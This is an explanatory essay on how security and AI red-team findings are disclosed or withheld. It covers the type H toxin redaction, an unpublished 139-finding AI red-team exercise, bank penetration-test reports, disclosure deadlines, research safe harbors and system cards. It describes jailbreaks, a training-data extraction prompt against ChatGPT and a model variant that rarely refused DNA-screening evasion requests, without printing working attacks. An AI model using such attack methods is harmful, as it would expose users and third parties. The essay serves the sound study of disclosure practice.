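The case of botulinum toxin "type H" shows what can be lost through one marked deletion, and how hard it can be to separate that loss from others. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby, and existing antitoxins supposedly could not neutralize it. In October 2013 the team reported it as an addition to the seven known types, A to G, but left out its gene sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no earlier life sciences publication that had been redacted over security concerns. The health reporter Helen Branswell noted at the time that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

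The details left in print were enough for a specialist to suspect a mistake. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that a combination of antitoxins against types A, B and F had protected mice in the team's own experiments, which suggested a hybrid of known types. The bacterium also made larger amounts of a second toxin, type B, and the effects of the two toxins are extremely difficult to tell apart in mice. But without the sequence or the bacterium, Johnson could not determine whether the team had made a mistake.

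Outside testing was slow to start. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterium in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). That was about three months after the papers came out. In December 2014, GBH (2014) reported the CDC's conclusion that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked. Government scientists published the sequence the same month. In the full study, published in June 2015, researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin found that the stockpiled antitoxin completely blocked the toxins in mice and in nerve cells. The study's first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker, but she called this a guess.

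Later work supports the correction. Arnon's team was wrong that no existing treatment would work, although the disputed toxin is harder to neutralize than the standard ones. In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016) disabled the gene for the second toxin so that they could test the disputed one alone, and available antitoxins neutralized it. But the review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that the antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against it than against the standard toxins. The original tests had also been fairly demanding. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that one research antitoxin had failed even at a ratio of 595 to 1, whereas a different combination later succeeded at ratios between 20 and 200 to 1.

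Arnon's refusal to share the live bacterium probably contributed more to the delay than the missing sequence did. The decisive tests used the bacterium, which a journal article could not have supplied, and he had resisted federal requests for it for two years. Still, the sequence would have offered another way to obtain the toxin. Johnson told NPR that with the genetic material the Wisconsin laboratory could have cloned the gene, then made and purified the toxin itself. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Germany, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognize patients poisoned by the new toxin. Lewis and colleagues judged the worst case to be a terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, and thought that the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure.

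Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair, was less critical of the journal and considered the redaction an effective way to publish the warning without the sequence. He objected to keeping the sequence from everyone, when the team could have shared it confidentially or set a date for its release. The journal's condition for release was flawed because it required somebody to develop an antitoxin when the stockpile already held one. Finding that out required the material that Arnon was withholding.

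Any reader who accepted the missing sequence because the government had apparently reviewed it was also mistaken. The journal's editorial stated that a government committee had reviewed and approved the submission of the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had never received the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

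### The 139 findings

Readers of the type H papers knew what was missing, but the public never got the report from a group of testers who attacked several companies' AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024.

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which was linked to NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organizers' account of the design. The organizers chose the testers from the 30 best scorers in an earlier online round with 457 participants. Four owners of AI models or applications had applied to have them tested. Two teams of testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk, then judged whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for such work. The paper gives no count of what they found, and a year after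 the event it still refers to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

The count became public through the press. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, puts it at 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. The targets included Meta's language model Llama and a tool that generates video avatars. One of the testers confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication*, that their report on their exploits was never published.

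Readers can therefore be fairly sure that flaws existed, but they can't learn much else. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts behind the 139 findings, so readers can't calculate a rate, and they don't break the findings down by product or severity. Company representatives attended and could have started repairs that week, but no public record shows whether they did. The total number of findings is usually one of the hardest facts for outsiders to learn about a red-team exercise, but here it is almost the only one made public.

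The report presumably described working attacks on products that people were using, including Llama, which anyone can download. That hazard would justify removing the attack texts, perhaps for years, but not the counts, the severity ratings or the criticism of NIST's guide.

The reported motives were different. Several people told WIRED that the aim was to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and the blog post draws attention to the date, January 2025. One tester suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Most of this testimony is anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the official reason is unknown. A former NIST employee also said that it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government was not the only obstacle. Nobody in The Decoder's account said that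 the report was too dangerous to publish. NIST also published other results from the same program in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the program's pilot evaluation.

In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for this kind of red teaming and for changes to NIST's framework. The testers had already found some of the risk categories in NIST's guide too vague to use, and their notes on the problem would have helped anyone revising it.

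## How penetration-test reports are divided among audiences

The Arlington testers' report was never published, and the public learned little beyond the number of findings. Companies that pay for a penetration test usually get several documents about it, written for different readers, so they can share some of the results while keeping the working attacks secret. For example, an engineer can receive the exact steps of an attack while a customer receives a short letter.

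### Five documents about one test

The table lists the usual documents, with the museum's quiz assistant as an example.

| Document | Usual readers | Contents | The museum's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical report | Engineers who will fix the flaws | Each attack step by step, with evidence | The three messages, the settings and all 40 transcripts |
| Executive summary | Managers and directors | Goals, overall risk, main causes, priorities for repair | Low risk, with advice to rewrite the standing instructions |
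| Redacted customer copy | Customers and partners, often under a confidentiality agreement | The technical report without details that an attacker could reuse | 6 successes in 40, without the messages or transcripts |
| Retest report | Engineers, managers and sometimes customers | The result of repeating each attack after the repair | 0 successes in 40 on version 3.3 |
| Letter of attestation | Anyone the tested company wants to reassure | Confirmation that a test took place, with its scope | One tester attacked version 3.2 for five hours |

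The technical report and the summary are often two parts of one file. The *Reporting* chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide for professional testers, says the technical part should cover failed attacks as well as successful ones. It should identify the machines testers couldn't break into and give the ratio of successes to failures for phishing, in which testers send staff deceptive emails.

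The executive summary is for the people who oversee security, and it reduces the test to an overall risk score with reasons. It must list every change made to the objectives during the test, which makes it harder to drop an area quietly after a bad result. The guide also suggests ending the technical report's conclusion "on a positive note", so anyone who reads only the conclusion may get too favorable an impression.

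HackerOne, which sells penetration tests, provides a full report and a letter of attestation. According to its *Pentest Deliverables*, the letter confirms the report's authenticity and scope, and customers typically show it to third parties as evidence that they had a test, without revealing details of the flaws.

A buyer who wants more than a letter, such as a hospital choosing software for patient records, may negotiate for a redacted copy of the report. This copy is probably the least standardized of the five documents. HackerOne doesn't list one among its deliverables, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard has no template for it, so the tested company may redact the report itself. The hospital should then ask whether the testers approved the edited version, because it may carry the testing firm's name even if the firm never saw it.

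A retest report shows whether the repairs worked. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) says that testers can verify a repair only by performing a "mirror copy" of the original test. It also describes a cheaper option, in which the responsible staff sign a document listing what they did, but calls skipping the technical check risky. HackerOne will issue a final report with the status "Fixed" once its testers have retested every finding and judged it fixed.

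All these documents depend on the testers' logs. NIST recommends that a manual log record, for each action, the time, the tester's name, the source and target machines, the tool and the exact command. With such a log, the organization can tell the testers' actions from a real intruder's, and the testers can answer an accusation that they caused an outage. If the organization has no rule on how long to keep the evidence, the test plan should set one.

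Some organizations bar outside testers from accessing the data after they submit the final report. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it can leave the tested company with the only copy. If a customer later doubts a redacted version, the testers can't check it against their own notes.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) gives similar advice for the payment card industry, covering report outlines, retests and evidence retention. It supplements the industry's security standard but doesn't replace any of its requirements. An organization can make such advice binding on its own testers. For example, the University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* requires tests to follow both the NIST and the PCI guidance.

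### A bank's test, from report to attestation

Large banks in the European Union work under much more detailed rules. *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years if the authorities select them, mainly for their importance and risk. In these tests, specialists attack the company's live systems, imitating the attackers most likely to target it.

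The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the contents and deadlines of the documents. Its method comes from TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank (ECB) red-teaming framework that national authorities can choose to adopt.

Suppose a large bank receives notice of a test. Its board has six months to approve a scope document that lists every critical function, such as payments, and explains any exclusions. A small internal control team manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the bank's systems. An outside intelligence firm studies likely attackers, and the head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios.

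The testers then attack for at least twelve weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.

The testers submit the red team test report within four weeks of the end of the attack. It must include the flags they reached and missed, the methods that worked and failed, any leg-ups, and any departures from the plan. It also gives the severity of each vulnerability and a recommended repair, and analyses the root causes of successful attacks.

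The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also requires evidence such as log files and screenshots. The report should state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be, because a test that imitates a hostile state may succeed with tools that an intermediate hacker could use.

A thief could use the penetration-test report to attack the bank, so the ECB requires testers to replace the bank's name with a code name and keep a register of all copies. The bank keeps the report and shares it with its defenders and with the test manager, an official who oversees the test for the authority. The test manager may ask for a version without sensitive information, such as machine names and network addresses, but can still find out what was removed, because the bank must at least let the test manager read the entire report on the bank's premises.

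The defenders learn of the test only when the attack is over, and then have ten weeks to submit their own report, which matches entries in the bank's logs to the testers' actions. The two teams also replay the attack together. The authority therefore gets two records of the same events from teams with different interests. A tester who invented a success would risk being caught when the defenders checked the logs, although a stealthy attack may leave few traces there.

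After the authority confirms that both reports contain what the rules require, the bank has eight weeks to submit a test summary and a repair plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes the summary as a "sanitised, high-level overview" for senior managers and authorities. The control team writes it and leaves out technical detail about the weaknesses, but must include the attack paths, the flags reached and missed, the leg-ups, the attacks defenders noticed, and the severity and causes of the findings.

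A reader of such a summary might learn that the testers reached the payment system only after the bank gave them a login, but not which machine they went through. The bank may want a flattering summary, but an authority that can read the full report must approve it.

The attestation comes last. One passage of the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has the lead test manager sign it, but another passage and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) give the job to the authority. The attestation contains:

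- the dates of the test and the length of the attack phase in days
- the critical functions in scope, and any that the testers did not test
- the other companies and authorities involved
- whether the bank used its own staff as testers, or hired testers who fell short of the usual requirements
- the documents that the authority examined, of which the ECB's template names eight, including both teams' full reports

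The attestation contains no findings. The ECB stresses that nobody passes or fails the test, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as a bank whose testers reached none. The attestation is therefore almost no evidence that a bank is secure, but it is good evidence that testers attacked the bank for at least twelve weeks, that an authority could see the results, and that the bank has an approved repair plan. If there is foul play or secrecy breaks down, the test manager can invalidate the test, and the bank then gets no attestation.

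The attestation is meant to let other authorities recognize the test. A bank with branches in several countries might otherwise face a separate test in each. When the bank's home authority announces a test, authorities in the other countries have 20 working days to ask to observe it or to assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope document, the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. If an authority took no part but has an agreement to share results, the bank should send it the summary, the plan and the attestation. An authority that relies on the attestation will therefore usually have the summary and the plan as well. The rules don't give the public any of these documents.

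### Audits published in full

Some security firms, such as Cure53 in Berlin and Trail of Bits in New York, have published many whole audit reports with their clients' agreement, usually after the client has had time to fix the flaws. A typical report describes each flaw, its severity and how an attacker could exploit it, and often says whether the client has fixed it.

Much of this work concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The old version usually stays in a public archive, so readers can verify a finding independently, without anyone's permission, by downloading that version, looking for the flaw where the auditors found it, and comparing the repaired code. The museum's visitors can't do this because version 3.2 is no longer on the website.

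Publishing a full report is safest once users have installed the fix. Many install updates late, and a detailed report can help someone attack them in the meantime. The client normally decides whether an audit becomes public, so it can publish selectively. This is harder for a bank to do with its threat-led tests, because the authority starts each one and will know about a bad result.

### What makes a short attestation credible

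An attestation with no findings would tell readers little if a company could write it about any test it liked. The bank's attestation tells them more, partly because the bank and the authority fix the scope before the attack. If the testers run out of time before they reach payments, the attestation has to list payments as untested. The bank needs the test manager's approval to drop payments from the scope during the test.

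The testers are also accountable. The European Commission normally requires an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and insurance against misconduct and negligence. The bank selects and pays the testers, which might tempt them to go easy on it, but the authority can block the contract if they don't meet the requirements. CREST's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA* argues that accreditation adds another check, because accredited firms also answer to the body that accredited them. CREST is promoting its own accreditation, so its warnings about unaccredited firms deserve some scepticism.

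The authority's access probably matters most. Its test manager gets a progress report at least once a week during the attack and can read the full report afterwards. With an ordinary letter of attestation, no official has this access, so the customer relies on the testing firm's word and the firm's fear of losing its reputation. But a customer with enough bargaining power can insist on seeing a redacted report or a retest before signing a contract.

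The bank's attestation lacks only a retest. The rules require a repair plan with expected completion dates, and the authority can issue the attestation while the bank is still making repairs. Supervisors may follow up on the plan, but the next compulsory test could be three years away. A software company that has had every finding retested can therefore offer its customers better evidence that the problems were fixed than the bank can offer another authority.

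### Would it work for AI?

AI developers could divide their red-team reports in the same way, and the test summary would be the easiest document to adopt. It could give the number of attempts, the kinds of attack that failed and any help the testers received, without including any working prompts.

Retesting an AI system is harder because a model's replies vary. If a conventional attack worked every time before a repair, one failed repeat is strong evidence that the repair blocked it. The attack on the museum's assistant worked in only 15 percent of conversations, so a single repeat would fail 85 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. The tester would need 19 failures in a row before the chance of such a run on an unrepaired assistant fell below 5 percent (0.85¹⁹ is about 0.046). "Fixed" therefore means little in an AI retest report without the number of attempts, and even a long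 run of failures can't rule out that a reworded request would succeed.

Many AI flaws have no complete repair, so developers who had to fix every finding before sharing a report would either never share one or define "fixed" very loosely. The European rules suit AI better in this respect because a bank can receive its attestation with flaws still open, provided it has described what it will do about each one and what could happen if it does nothing.

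Scope is a bigger obstacle. A bank can list its critical functions, but there is no agreed list for a general-purpose model. A developer could truthfully attest that outsiders had tested its model for help with biological weapons whether one expert had spent an afternoon on it or a large team had spent six months. Scope also includes the version tested. AI testers often get an early snapshot of the model, while a bank's testers attack its live systems.

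The museum's position is closer to the bank's, because its assistant has one secret to protect and one public chat window. Attestations may therefore work better for narrow products than for the general models behind them. A useful attestation for a general model would list at least the version, the kinds of harm that testers covered and skipped, the hours they spent, and which safeguards were on.

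The public is also in a weaker position than the usual readers of an attestation. A business customer can refuse to buy, and a banking authority can demand documents. People who use a chatbot, or who might be harmed by someone else's use of it, generally have no contract with the tester and can't ask for the full report. They need someone like the test manager, who can read everything and refuse to approve the test. AI audit laws may eventually create that role. Without it, a developer's attestation resembles HackerOne's letter more than the bank's and is about as credible as the firm that signed it.

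## How coordinated disclosure limits secrecy in time

The bank's customers never see its test report. When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used software product, the practice is instead to keep the details secret for a limited period, called an embargo, and then publish them. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, where a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

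### From a private report to public details

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the museum's online ticket shop, which runs on software that a vendor sells to hundreds of museums. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. When OpenAI finds flaws in other organizations' software, it prefers to write to their security email addresses or use GitHub's private reporting, and it normally avoids public bug trackers. The report should contain enough detail for the vendor to repeat the attack. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws that outsiders find in its own websites and systems, Anthropic asks for the severity, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the attack works.

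The vendor then acknowledges the report, which Anthropic promises to do within three business days. The acknowledgment later serves as evidence of when the vendor knew about the flaw. During the embargo, the vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix. It releases the fix with an advisory, a short public notice listing the affected versions and what to install. The technical details come last, once users have had time to update. By then, some attackers may have worked out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

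A vendor could prolong the embargo indefinitely by never finishing the fix, so many finders set a deadline. Anthropic sets no deadline in the policy for its own systems. It asks researchers to disclose nothing until it gives them written notice, though it also says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

### The deadlines

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known disclosure deadlines. Anthropic has a policy for flaws it finds in other people's software with its Claude models. The table gives the rules in Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

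| Situation | Google Project Zero | Anthropic, for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No fix by the deadline | Details on day 90 | Details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others |
| Fix released in time | Details 30 days after the fix | Full technical details generally 30 days after the fix |
| Fix nearly ready | Up to 14 more days on request, with details on day 120 | Possibly 14 more days on request |
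| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 3-day grace period | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Under its rule, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw on day 77 if the vendor fixes it on day 47, and on day 113 if the vendor fixes it on day 83. The two can also agree to publish earlier.

Flaws that Anthropic reports before the new year keep its old 90-day deadline. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will shorten its window too, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to the growing chance of rediscovery. A 90-day window made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose,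 with invented numbers, that somebody else has a 5 percent chance each month of finding the same flaw. Over three months, the chance is about 14 percent. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30 percent, the three-month chance is about 66 percent, and the flaw will probably not stay secret for as long as the vendor asks.

Anthropic's exceptions give it considerable discretion over timing. It will negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a technical standard. When a flaw affects many projects at once, it aims to inform all of them before the public. If a maintainer (whoever is in charge of the software) doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who wants 45 days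 rather than 30 has a reason to call a flaw moderate. The new timelines also don't apply to findings made by AI that no human has reviewed.

A deadline also has to be enforced to limit secrecy. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had not been made public within its 90-day limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and says it will then publish the reports.

### What outsiders can check, and when

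During an embargo, outsiders must rely on what the finder and perhaps the vendor tell them. Afterwards, anyone with a copy of the old version can run the proof of concept. A finder who exaggerates a flaw or a vendor that plays it down therefore risks exposure within months, so both parties' claims during the embargo are somewhat more credible.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has given the public something to check even earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025), who introduced the policy, wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' components. A chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers pass it on to their customers, and the phone makers can ask about the fix sooner if they know it is coming. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a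 blueprint for attackers" because it contains no technical details.

On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero listed 44 unfixed flaws still within the deadline and six that had passed it. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the team had reported the oldest of them 231 days earlier. The list also shows that a flaw in Samsung's Xclipse graphics processor took 94 days to fix and one in Microsoft Windows took eight.

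Such a list makes selective reporting harder, because Project Zero announces each flaw before it knows how well the vendor will respond. Anyone who had saved the page could notice if an entry disappeared. Unlike the cryptographic commitments in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, though, the list doesn't let readers check whether a report's content was changed later.

### Public identifiers and severity scores

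Most disclosures of software flaws also use a shared catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each entry has a number made up of "CVE", a year and a serial number, and lists the product, the affected versions, a short description and links to further information. Approved organizations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. OpenAI, for instance, assigns them for flaws that outsiders report in its products.

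Before anyone publishes an exploit, a museum that uses the ticket software can look up the record to see whether its own version is affected. It can also tell whether the vendor's advisory and the researcher's announcement describe the same flaw, which is hard to judge from two vague descriptions. If the vendor assigned the number, the record is also an admission by the party with the most reason to deny the flaw. A record is weaker evidence if someone else assigned the number, since vendors sometimes dispute records. Readers also can't count the records to learn how many flaws are known. OpenAI's policy, for example, covers only flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes.

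Many records include a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to click on something, and how badly the attack compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A public formula turns the answers into a number. Under version 3.1, a vulnerability scores 9.8 if it is easy to exploit over the internet without an account or a victim's help, and the attack fully compromises all three. If the attacker first needs an administrator's account, the score drops to 7.2.

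Because scorers usually publish their answers along with the number, an outsider can recalculate the score and see which assumption it depends on. That is much better than an undefined "critical". But the outsider can't tell whether the answers are true until the technical details come out, or until someone proves them by other means. (A zero-knowledge proof could in principle do this during the embargo.)

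Neither tool works well for AI models. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, so a trick like the museum's proofreader messages probably wouldn't get a CVE number. The scoring formula has a deeper problem. When a chatbot gives its own user dangerous instructions, no private data leaks, nobody alters any records and the service keeps running. If the scorer answers "none" to all three questions about impact as a result, the score is 0.

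### Permission to look for flaws

Disclosure requires someone willing to test a product and tell its maker what they find. Many software companies encourage this with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the equivalent work on models. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Some researchers, unsure what they were allowed to publish, shared findings only with close contacts.

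"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers and would waive the terms of service that forbid their tests. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the proposal, a company should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from researchers whose findings it disliked. The commitments could not protect researchers from criminal charges, because only governments can do that.

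Companies have adopted the legal safe harbor more readily than the technical one. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 the penetration-testing company HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* for other companies to adopt. The statement closely follows the legal proposal, with an exemption from the terms of service and a promise not to sue, but it has no appeals process for suspended accounts. Adoption is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

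Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and sends jailbreak reports to a separate email address, so it is unclear how far the safe harbor protects someone who finds a jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) has opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, which at least gives people a place to report them.

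A safe harbor also covers only the systems of the company offering it. The museum could adopt HackerOne's text and welcome attacks on its quiz assistant, but it couldn't authorize anyone to attack the language model it rents.

### One flaw, several developers

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues published a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in AI systems. Its successor, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), cites it for the complaint that reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. *FLARE-AI* also draws on the earlier paper to define a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anybody intended harm. This definition covers jailbreaks as well as bad medical advice that a chatbot gives to a well-meaning user.

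The 2026 paper compares 12 existing reporting systems. Three allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organizations, and the number of fields ranges from 7 to 53. Most ask for the model's name but have no standard field for its version or how the reporter accessed it, information developers said they needed. The paper found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

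To deal with this, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many developers, databases and coordinators at once. It stores nothing by default, to avoid creating a central archive of unrepaired flaws that would attract attackers. Several organizations have committed to connecting to it. This is progress on the 2025 complaint, but the team has not yet measured whether people report more flaws or developers fix them faster. People whose findings affect several AI services are still usually expected to write to each one separately, as Anthropic asks in its policy. *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early, undated Anthropic statement, described a pilot in which AI developers would disclose risks to one another.

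Even when every developer gets the report, they may not finish their fixes at the same time. If five developers each have an 80 percent chance of blocking an attack within 60 days, and the chances are independent, all five will be ready only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ is about 0.33). If some aren't ready, the researcher has to choose between publishing anyway, which exposes those developers' users, and making everyone else wait.

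### A dated example

An AI flaw can go through the full coordinated disclosure process. On July 11, 2023, researchers led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind found that a simple prompt made ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published the finding 90 days later, on November 28, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

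For those 90 days the team withheld the whole finding from the public. On the last day it released the prompt, the method and the results together, so other people could try the attack themselves. It still blacked out personal details in the published examples. Those redactions took very little useful evidence away from readers, who could judge whether the model had memorized its training text without seeing details such as phone numbers.

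The researchers also warned that blocking their prompt would be much easier than stopping the model from memorizing text, so OpenAI could stop this attack without fixing the memorization that made it possible. A vendor that repairs a coding error, by contrast, can usually identify the line that caused it.

### Flaws without a patch

Project Zero's deadline works partly because vendors want to avoid embarrassment and know how to write a fix. If nobody knows how to fix a flaw, the developer can't respond to the pressure, and publishing on day 90 still gives attackers the details.

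Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to separate the two situations. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is clearly undesirable, could soon lead to harm through misuse, and has a specific, feasible fix. The most serious jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and withholds it from the public for no more than 60 days. It classes most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in distress, as behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give advance notice. If the developer is unlikely to fix the problem soon and attackers would gain little from knowing about it, waiting mainly deprives people of a reason to choose a safer product.

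That division seems sensible, although universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, don't fit it neatly. They are among the most dangerous findings and the least likely to be completely fixed. The policy lets Transluce withhold details if publishing them would do more harm than good, especially for models that people can download. Transluce can also withhold some attack texts to test whether a fix works on wording the developer hasn't seen. In either case, the material could stay secret permanently, but readers would still get the finding and some examples.

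A jailbreak that has been fixed may also start working again. A software company normally builds its next version on the repaired code, but an AI developer may train a new model without the fix, or one that responds to it differently, so an attack prompt that is harmless when published could work again six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened to applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biology test questions. OpenAI later moved the program's scope to a newer model, GPT-5.6.

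Participants in the GPT-5.5 program had to keep all prompts, replies and findings confidential under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy about the fact that somebody won is harder to defend than secrecy about the prompts, since a successful prompt might also work on the next model. Unless a confidentiality agreement has an end date, a developer can keep even a harmless result secret indefinitely, which disclosure deadlines were meant to prevent. A developer could avoid this by announcing at the start that it will publish the number of participants, attempts and successes on a set date, and withhold only the prompts and replies.

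Coordinated disclosure is least suited to dangerous capabilities. A model that can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step is working as designed, and the same knowledge helps legitimate students. There is no fix to wait for, so the hazard may be just as great on day 91 as on day 1. The publisher could instead wait for a defence outside the model, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The journal that published the type H toxin papers made a similar choice when it tied the release of the sequence to a new antitoxin. A publisher that sets such a condition can't control when the secrecy ends, because the defence depends on other people, who may not know that publication is waiting on their work.

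## What system cards say about red-team results they withhold

When a flaw has no patch, the developer can't promise to publish the full details after 90 days. It can still describe the flaw in the model's system card, and most readers will see only that description.

More than 50 outside experts attacked GPT-4, and OpenAI's March 2023 system card printed some of their prompts beside replies from an early version and the released one. The accompanying technical report left out the model's size and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Because OpenAI gave the two reasons together, readers couldn't tell which details would have helped an attacker and which would have helped a rival. Readers of the 2026 cards often have the same difficulty.

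### From a test result to a paragraph

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its outside test of OpenAI's new model. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access to the model on October 26. It sent preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later.

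OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block requests that the model might accept. The most important finding came from a SecureBio test of whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them before release. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards blocked every request throughout.

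OpenAI could therefore have truthfully written either that the launch model refused every request on this test or that one layer of protection almost never refused until an outsider reported the problem. The second statement gives readers more reason to want outside testing, because OpenAI had either missed the gap in its own checks or not yet checked for it. A developer writes its own system card, so it chooses which statement to include even when someone else did the testing.

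A result can also lose detail as it passes between people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes developers producing model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many in-house teams or outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. Suppose the museum's tester reports that 6 of 40 conversations revealed the quiz answer. The tester's manager writes "about 15 percent", the product team changes that to "occasionally", and a lawyer adds "in limited testing". Nobody has lied, but the edits have removed detail without protecting the proofreader messages.

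*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of system cards from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, judges a card by whether an outsider can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If they can't, they are left with "a summary of institutional judgement".

### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to make such claims easier to trace. It is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its checklist has 28 questions in six groups, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so 22 or 23 apply to a typical test. The table shows how the museum might answer them, using its record and a few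 invented details.

| Group | What the report should give | The museum's answer |
|---|---|---|
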